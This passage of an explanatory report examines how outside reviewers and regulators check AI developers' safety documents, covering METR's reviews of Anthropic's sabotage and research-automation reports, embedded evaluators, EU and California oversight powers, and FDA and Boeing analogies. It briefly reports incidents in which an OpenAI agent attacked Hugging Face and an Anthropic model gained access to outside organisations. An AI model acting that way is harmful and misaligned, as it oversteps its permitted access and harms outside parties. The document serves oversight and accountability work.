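The questions revealed a larger weakness, which was that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, Anthropic could still have reported 0 of 16. The survey also had a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see", which METR thought might nudge staff towards low answers. It asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software, but Anthropic left the word "modest" out of its report.

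METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to show this. It would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible reports that the model had automated an important field.

METR again wrote a second version of its review. This version does not mention the missing answer or the word "modest" because METR expected Anthropic to correct both. It describes a report that Anthropic had not yet published, so a reader who relies on it should check that Anthropic made the corrections.

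### Asking a developer to confirm that nothing is missing

METR took a more direct approach in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny with a brief explanation. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic had shared everything it knew of that researchers would consider essential for estimating the model's dangerous autonomous abilities.

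This second assumption is close to Milgrom's "I have reported everything I know." Like a full list of tests, it is easier to prove wrong than silence. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers, so only METR and people inside Anthropic could compare those answers with other evidence.

The checklist exposed at least one mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The people answering the checklist apparently did not know of this evidence, so reading the unredacted text would not have revealed it.

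METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, who reported nothing substantially inconsistent with the checklist. Suppose an answer were false and a quarter of the relevant staff knew it. One randomly chosen interview would have a 25% chance of reaching someone who knew, while ten would have a chance of

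1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

Even ten interviews would be less reliable if the company chose whom the reviewer met.

Over the whole pilot, the number of issues fell from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant, although some of those at the end were new. METR could not check everything it received. For example, it had no way to directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

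### Who can stop or change a review

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review of its reports, but did not. METR said the process was still a pilot and that it wanted future agreements to allow the developer only to redact sensitive information. Anthropic's check of the sabotage review led METR to reword its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from Opus 4.5's. METR said none of its major conclusions depended on the omitted detail.

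A developer's veto over publishing reviews can mislead readers if they see only the reviews the developer liked. Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, readers would have had reason to ask why.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies received a courtesy draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the public report. However, until a company had approved the use of its unpublished information, it could withdraw silently, for any reason. Readers therefore cannot tell whether other companies took part at first and then withdrew.

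The companies could also redact or anonymise unpublished information about themselves. METR noted a redaction in the text only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details were removed without any notice to readers. It acknowledged setting a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

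| Review | What METR saw | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 pilot, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, checklist answers, one interview | Anthropic checked the text and changed nothing |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal critique, answers to over two dozen questions | Anthropic had a veto, and METR reworded one issue |
| Automated research section, May 2026 | Supplementary document, survey questions, summaries of follow-ups | Anthropic had a veto and made no redactions |
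| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Internal models and unpublished information from four companies | No company approved the report, but each controlled its own information and could leave silently |

A reader can presume that a review is complete, as with the developer's document, but METR's disclosures limit how much the reader should presume. The Frontier Risk Report is a good source for METR's conclusions, but it does not claim to list everything the companies asked METR to remove.

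### When Anthropic's own policy requires a review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, commits the company to a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats considered, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and "any other considerations material to our risk analysis". Because of this last requirement, Anthropic cannot defend a material omission on the grounds that the policy did not list the missing item.

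Under Anthropic's policy, each report covers the company's models and actions up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. It may include later information, but Anthropic does not guarantee that this information is complete, so readers should not presume that it is.

Anthropic may redact material for reasons that include legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It must disclose every redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason for each. It may withhold material from outside reviewers only when necessary to obey the law or protect its legal rights.

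A review is mandatory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has "significantly redacted" the report. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has probably helped double the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if its public version lacks information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, leaving readers unable to meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

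This definition resembles the legal test for materiality, but Anthropic's own leaders and governing bodies apply it. A heavily redacted report needs no review if Anthropic thinks its models fall below the capability threshold. A report on a highly capable model also needs no review if Anthropic thinks the redactions are minor. The definition covers only redactions, so it excludes facts that Anthropic leaves out without marking the omission.

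Anthropic used the survey to help rule out that a model had crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, and METR thought the survey was weak evidence. The capability condition matters because, if Anthropic relied on similar evidence to place a model below the new threshold, it would also no longer have a duty to let an outsider check.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from Anthropic's board, can request a review even when neither condition is met, and it must approve the reviewer. Mowshowitz (2026), whose blog appears elsewhere as thezvi, noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review for the August 2026 report and thought it should do so next time.

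The policy gives reviewers more freedom to publish than METR had in March. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct. They have to assess the same four aspects of the redactions that METR did. They also judge whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, but the policy does not require them to search Anthropic's files for facts the report left out.

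Employees could fill part of this gap because they may know what their colleagues found. Anthropic must give the fully unredacted report to at least 200 of them, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Until version 3.4, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted report. Anthropic narrowed the group because some information was important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely. The change leaves fewer people who could notice an omission.

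Other developers have also accepted outside scrutiny of unpublished material. OpenAI answered a similar checklist for METR's evaluation of GPT-5 and took part in the Frontier Risk Report, as did Google and Meta. Those agreements covered particular exercises, whereas Anthropic's policy sets conditions under which a future report must go to a reviewer.

### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match this. Apollo Research supported the idea in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), arguing that tests of a finished model come too late because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still training the model or using it internally. An evaluator present during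 that period may also see tests that the company never writes up.

Anthropic and OpenAI first had to agree with the evaluators on who would control publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as of October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, while it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

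Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

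On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's stated aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Such access is more ambitious than a review of one report because METR can in principle find information that nobody chose to send it.

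OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the assessment. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and also publish its findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

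Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, summarising a TechCrunch report, says their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo may publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo publishes.

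These terms are better suited to checking whether particular claims are true than to finding omissions. If OpenAI and Apollo agreed to examine one model's tests, a worrying result from another model could fall outside the agreement. thezvi praises OpenAI's choice of assessors and thinks the plan may fulfil the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September, but he argues that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

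Staff also need to feel able to speak to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who are afraid to speak are less likely to tell an evaluator about a missing test.

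### Whether partial access is better than none

METR's record is good evidence that even partial access to unpublished material is useful. Its questions led Anthropic to correct its account of training pressure on the chain of thought, and its second look at the survey revealed a miscounted answer. A reader with only the public documents could have learned from the system card that five employees had first answered differently, but not that one of them had never directly answered the question.

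The case against is that people may trust a document more than the review justifies. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a report has a material omission. A reviewer who would notice such an omission half the time examines the report and finds none. The chance that one exists is then

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 11%

If the reviewer's access were so narrow that they would notice only one omission in ten, the chance would fall only to about 18%. A reader who took either review as proof that the report was complete would be overconfident, much more so with the second.

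A small team may also miss things it is allowed to see. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer because employee-level access gives them more material than they can read. He would still rather have METR inside Anthropic than not. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the arrangement without that reservation and hopes other developers will adopt it.

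Reviewers also have reasons to avoid conflict with the companies they examine. A commenter on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report argues that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR's account of how it handled redactions supports this concern, although METR stands by its conclusions. Apollo Research's proposed *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence over decisions.

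On balance, partial access is worth having if readers can tell how much the reviewer saw. METR's statement that it had not reviewed unmarked omissions helps readers judge this, even though it makes the review less reassuring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo could therefore publish a list of what it asked to see and did not receive, with OpenAI's reason for each refusal. Readers would then know where an omission could still be hidden.

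## How regulators use documents they cannot fully check

Regulators can often demand documents and punish false answers, whereas outside reviewers see only what a developer agrees to share. But regulators still start from documents developers write about themselves, and they cannot repeat every test those documents describe. The less the law lets them receive, demand and test, the more they need to presume that a document is complete.

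### What EU regulators receive

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Each provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are largely exempt from the first two duties.

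The Act places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties, but providers keep the technical documentation and hand it over only on request. Of the four basic documents, the Act requires only the training summary to be public. A result missing from a system card may therefore be in the technical documentation, and a detailed card does not show that the documentation meets the Act's requirements.

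The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Signatories fill in a standard Model Documentation Form, which marks the items meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. They must keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release, so an investigator could see what a provider had written on a given date without relying on its changelog.

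Signatories also send the AI Office a model report by the time they release a model with systemic risk, or an interim report if they have good reason to be late. The report has much in common with a safety case. The provider must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

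The samples help a reader judge what a test measured. If Larkfield had to attach five conversations from its injection test, the reader might notice that none of them involved a calendar. But Larkfield would attach samples only from the evaluations it reported, so the calendar run would still be missing.

### What following the Code proves

A provider may rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the Code's text, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could find that a provider had broken the Act even if the provider had kept every commitment in the Code.

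A harmonised standard has a stronger effect. A provider that meets one has a presumption of conformity, so the Commission must treat it as complying with the duties the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet. A provider that uses neither route must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

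Signing the Code still has practical value because it affects how the Commission uses its powers, though it doesn't change who has the burden of proof. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments and may take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. It has also said that providers that don't sign may receive more requests for information.

Even the presumption of conformity would not let a document be presumed complete, because a provider would have to meet the standard before the presumption applied. If the standard required the provider to report all its cyber tests and it left one out, it would not have met the standard on that point. The AI Office could then dispute that the provider met the standard, without having to rebut the presumption itself.

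### The first requests for information

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to its *Article 91* page, it can request the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for anything they leave out.

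The Act caps these fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so an omission that careful staff could not have noticed should not lead to a fine.

The word "incomplete" makes this power useful against omissions. Suppose a developer reports one simulated cyberattack test and leaves out a second, more worrying one. The AI Office could ask for a list of every such test, including abandoned ones. If the developer left the second test off that list, it could face a fine even if it had never made a misleading public statement.

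If the AI Office asked only for the data behind the published results, the developer could answer fully without mentioning the second test. Even with the broader question, the AI Office would have to learn of the test from a source other than the developer's answer.

The Commission first used its power to request information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, declined to name the companies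 in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

In October, Virkkunen discussed the EU AI Office's safety requests to OpenAI and Anthropic at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the requests followed incidents that summer in which an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. It therefore did not presume that they were complete, and it could act on its doubts without first proving that anything was missing.

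Officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before the public learned of them. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One difficulty may be that the Act's duties generally apply to models on the EU market, whereas these incidents happened during the companies' own tests.

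Mätzler notes that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about a finished AI system under the AI Office's control, and can be fined only for an incorrect or misleading reply. If the Commission issues a formal decision, the company can also be fined for an incomplete reply. Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, makes no such distinction and requires the provider to supply what the Commission asks for, so a model provider that treated a "simple" request as optional would be taking a risk.

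### What the public training summaries leave out

The training summaries give outsiders a rare chance to compare documents with a legal template. AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found 39 summaries and evaluated 38 of them in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its preliminary view was that another 20 models lacked a required summary, not counting older models whose deadline falls in 2027. It gave most summaries about a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness.

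These counts do not give a reliable rate of missing documents, because one summary can cover several models. Google published one summary for a whole model family, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, and these summaries often differed in important ways. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL acknowledges that OpenAI might not need a second summary if Sol is based on Luna and does not differ significantly from it.

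Other gaps are easier to establish. The template asks which websites a provider's crawlers visited, and AIAL found no provider that named specific sites. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not give the version, so a reader cannot work out which pages were in the training data. Some did not name their crawlers, and website owners need those names to block them.

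AIAL also found statements that commit the provider to very little. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which would be true whether or not it had used them on the model in question. A checklist scorer might count such an entry as present, but the AI Office could ask Microsoft what it did.

AIAL compared each summary with the template and the Act, but it could not inspect the training data. Its assessment is strong evidence that many summaries are not list-complete, but a summary that named every website could still omit a dataset and pass. The Commission's requests to more than 30 companies suggest that it shares the concern about missing documents, though it has not endorsed AIAL's grades.

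### When the Commission can test a model itself

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model directly when the information it has gathered is not enough to assess compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risk, in particular after an alert from a scientific panel that advises the Commission. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API, the interface that other software uses, or through other means, including source code.

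Before it asks for access to a model, the AI Office can question the provider about its internal testing. This would be a good time to ask for a full list of tests, because the provider would know the AI Office might soon repeat some of them. According to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, draft procedural rules would also let the Commission inspect model weights and the infrastructure a provider uses to run its models.

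A regulator's own test can reveal a risk that nobody reported, but it can't show on its own that the developer hid a result. If the AI Office found that a model completed 7 of 10 simulated attacks, it would need the developer's records to tell whether the developer had left out a similar result or had never tried the tools the AI Office used.

No Article 92 evaluation appears to be public yet, so nobody can say how often the AI Office will use the power or how good its tests will be. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which gives providers another reason to answer its questions properly.

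### What California and other states receive

California's SB 53 gives the state less information. Besides publishing their frameworks and transparency reports, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026) says they do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set out in writing. These summaries can cover models that have no public card because nobody outside the company uses them.

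SB 53 requires all covered developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause death or injury, or harm on a catastrophic scale. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls this a high bar. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for recommendations on widening the definition to include losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack. His request suggests that the law may not have required a report of an incident that OpenAI had disclosed to the Commission.

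ObjectSecurity, a software security company, notes that from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must publish yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports. The summaries will be anonymised and combined, so readers will learn how common incidents are but may not be able to tell which system card omitted one.

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended before the law passed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines how to put the approach into practice. The state trusts developers to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the developers' claims. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this produces evidence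 for later laws without fixing rules too early.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues are more favourable to the law but agree that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and better information about serious incidents. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another the Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

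ARI's criticism is largely right about current law. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas in an investigation, but needs a reason to open one. The table compares the powers that apply before anyone goes to court.

| | EU, general-purpose models | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator receives without asking | Model reports from Code signatories, and serious incident reports | Summaries of risks from internal use, and critical incident reports |
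| What it can demand | Technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance | Documents by subpoena, in an investigation by the Attorney General |
| What it can test | The model, with access that may include source code | SB 53 gives no power to test a model |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An auditor could ask for records that a developer would not send to the state, but many customers may have adopted and replaced a model before an auditor looks at its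 documents. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking a month apart.

### What an audit is worth in California

In September 2026, California passed two laws on auditing AI. One of them, SB 813, lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Earlier drafts of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made certification an affirmative defence, meaning that a developer who proved it was certified could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage.

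Legislators then replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May 2025 version, under which a court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. This presumption, which has since been dropped, concerned the developer's conduct, as did the one that Colorado passed and later replaced.

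Under the final text, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A court may consider the audit, but the burden of proof does not shift. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* interprets the clause as a possible mitigating factor for developers but says its exact meaning is unclear. An audit could also help the person harmed if the auditor warned the developer about a fault and the developer ignored the warning.

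SB 813 doesn't require developers to be audited. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who authored the bill, calls the framework voluntary and says the law takes effect on January 1. The final text doesn't create a presumption that an audited developer's documents are complete.

The companion law, AB 1405, does more to expose gaps. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor's report must describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, along with "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available". If Larkfield refused to show an auditor test logs that were important to the audit, the auditor would have to report this. METR has published similar limits voluntarily, but the law will require registered auditors in California to state them.

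However, the auditor must give this report only to the company it audited, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The state's online registry will include each auditor's procedures and qualifications, but not its reports. A customer who hears that Larkfield "passed an audit" should therefore ask for the page on limitations. The auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for ten years, so an investigator may be able to obtain them later.

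From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that developers need to comply with state law. Newsom ordered agencies to open the registry sooner, but Mondaq's guide gives two dates for the new deadline, May 1 and December 1, 2027.

Auditors may also lack independence, because developers choose and pay them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, acknowledges this conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Her law bars auditors from reviewing their own work or seeking a job with the company during an audit. SB 813 allows market-rate fees but no payment that depends on the result. Under either law, an auditor could still worry about losing a client.

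California may soon go further. Newsom's September order asked experts whether outsiders should verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). The experts' recommendations, which he released on November 18, include baseline standards set by the state, compulsory independent testing throughout training and deployment, and wider incident reporting (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Developers would have to comply only if legislators adopted these recommendations.

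### How much a spot check can find

A regulator that receives hundreds of claims can check a random sample of them. Suppose 5% of a developer's claims are wrong. The probability that 20 checks find at least one wrong claim is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

To have a 95% chance of finding one, the regulator needs 59 checks, since

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

| Share of claims that are wrong | Chance that 20 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
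|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

These figures assume that the regulator recognises every wrong claim it checks. Chaudhury's audit suggests that this would require access to the underlying evidence. If 5% of claims were wrong and the regulator recognised only half of the wrong claims it checked, 20 checks would give it a 40% chance of recognising at least one, and it would need 119 checks to raise that chance to 95%.

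A random sample is also no more likely to include an important claim than a minor one. Suppose a document contains 300 claims and the only wrong one is the claim on which the release decision depended. A sample of 59 would include it about 20% of the time. In every document, the regulator should therefore check the few claims that support the main conclusion and sample the rest.

A spot check of this kind covers only the claims the developer chose to include. Larkfield's figure of 98% resistance is accurate, so its card could pass 59 checks, or a check of every sentence, without anyone learning about the calendar run. If a developer removed every unfavourable result from a document, it might do better than one that included them, because it would contain fewer disputed claims.

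Financial auditors deal with the same problem. They check that recorded sales took place by picking entries in the accounts and looking for the delivery notes, and they check for missing sales by picking delivery notes and looking for the matching entries. A regulator could likewise check for omissions by picking test runs from a developer's internal logs and looking for each one in the documents.

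If a log contains 400 test runs and the documents omit 20 (5%), a random sample of 59 runs has at least a 95% chance of including an omitted one. The developer could then explain the omission. Many runs will have crashed or duplicated others, and those needn't be documented. Larkfield's engineers would have had to defend their belief that the set-up was faulty to someone outside the company.

Sampling from a developer's log of tests works only if the log is complete. If the people who wrote the card also compiled the log, it could have the same gaps. Automatic records, such as the list of jobs run on the developer's servers, are harder to edit selectively, and a regulator could compare them with the log before choosing a sample. The Commission could probably request such records under Article 91 if it needed them to assess compliance, but SB 53 gives California no routine way to do so.

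### When the FDA stops relying on a company's data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve a medicine based largely on data from the company that wants to sell it. In the late 1980s, investigators found that some makers of generic drugs had bribed FDA staff or submitted false data. The FDA responded in 1991 with a policy now called the Application Integrity Policy.

Under this policy, the FDA first looks for a pattern of wrongful acts, such as untrue statements of material fact, that raises significant questions about whether a company's data are reliable. If it finds one, it generally stops its scientific review of the affected applications until it has resolved those questions. It expects the company to identify what went wrong and who was involved, have outsiders audit its data, and carry out a plan to correct the problems. The FDA's procedures also cover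 patterns of error caused by negligence or poor systems, so it does not always have to prove intent to deceive.

In 2009, the FDA applied the policy to a factory in Paonta Sahib, India, owned by the drug maker Ranbaxy. It had found that the factory falsified data, and it stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from there. Evidence about some of the factory's documents was enough for the FDA to stop trusting the others, without having to find false data in each application.

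An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule. It would presume that a developer's documents were complete until the developer showed a pattern of material omissions, and would then require outside confirmation of that developer's later claims, including those about new models. A new developer would still receive the presumption even if a competitor had lost it.

Such a rule should give more weight to errors that a company knew about and withheld, or discovered and failed to fix, than to errors it voluntarily corrected. Anthropic, for example, disclosed several errors in which its scoring programs read a model's reasoning. A regulator that simply counted admitted errors would penalise Anthropic more than a developer that never looked for them.

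The FDA also has more leverage, because a company cannot sell a new drug without its approval. AI developers do not need approval from the AI Office or California before they release a model. If either regulator stopped believing a developer's documents, the developer could keep selling the model unless the regulator used another power, such as the Commission's power to restrict a model.

### Incomplete information about the Boeing 737 MAX

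A regulator with strong powers can still approve a product on incomplete information. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing originally designed MCAS to operate only in unusual high-speed conditions and to move the horizontal part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, during development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

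In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decided what training pilots needed. The deception concerned the change to MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022. The FAA group had left MCAS out of its report, and airlines' manuals and training materials did not explain it. Two of the aircraft later crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, MCAS had reacted to false readings from a sensor.

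Boeing's first description of MCAS was accurate but became incomplete when Boeing changed the design. An AI developer can create a similar gap by training a model further or giving it new tools after testing and documenting it. The Code of Practice requires signatories to update their model reports when they have reason to believe the justification for release no longer holds. A regulator should also ask, just before relying on a document, what the developer has changed since writing it.

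A panel of international aviation authorities found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to recognise what the whole system could do. AI documentation is open to the same problem, because a government can hold a fact that never reaches the official who needs it. Under the Code's form, the AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on a model receive different items. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of risk, while the Attorney General investigates misleading statements.

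The FAA could have demanded more documents and run its own tests of MCAS, but it delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents in this role reported undue pressure. Embedded evaluators of AI models would work for a separate organisation, which should better protect them from such pressure, but the developer would still control much of what they see.

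### Reports from staff

Employees can tell a regulator directly about what a document omits. The FDA learned about Ranbaxy's false data partly from Dinesh Thakur, a former manager who had helped investigate the problem internally. He contacted the agency in 2005, more than three years before it suspended review of the Paonta Sahib applications. An inspector who had only checked Ranbaxy's applications against one another might have found nothing wrong, because someone who invents data can make it consistent.

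SB 53 protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. If the developer retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must meet a higher standard of proof, clear and convincing evidence, to show that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. A salesperson who heard about a hidden test would probably not qualify. SB 53 also would not protect Larkfield's engineers for reporting the calendar run, because a leak of a law firm's email is not a catastrophic risk, though other employment laws might help them. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees when they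 report that the auditor broke its rules, which is different from reporting that the developer hid something.

The EU's general whistleblower protections have applied to reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. They cover current staff, former employees and contractors. The AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. A researcher in San Francisco can report through it, but European employment protections may not help if an American company dismisses them.

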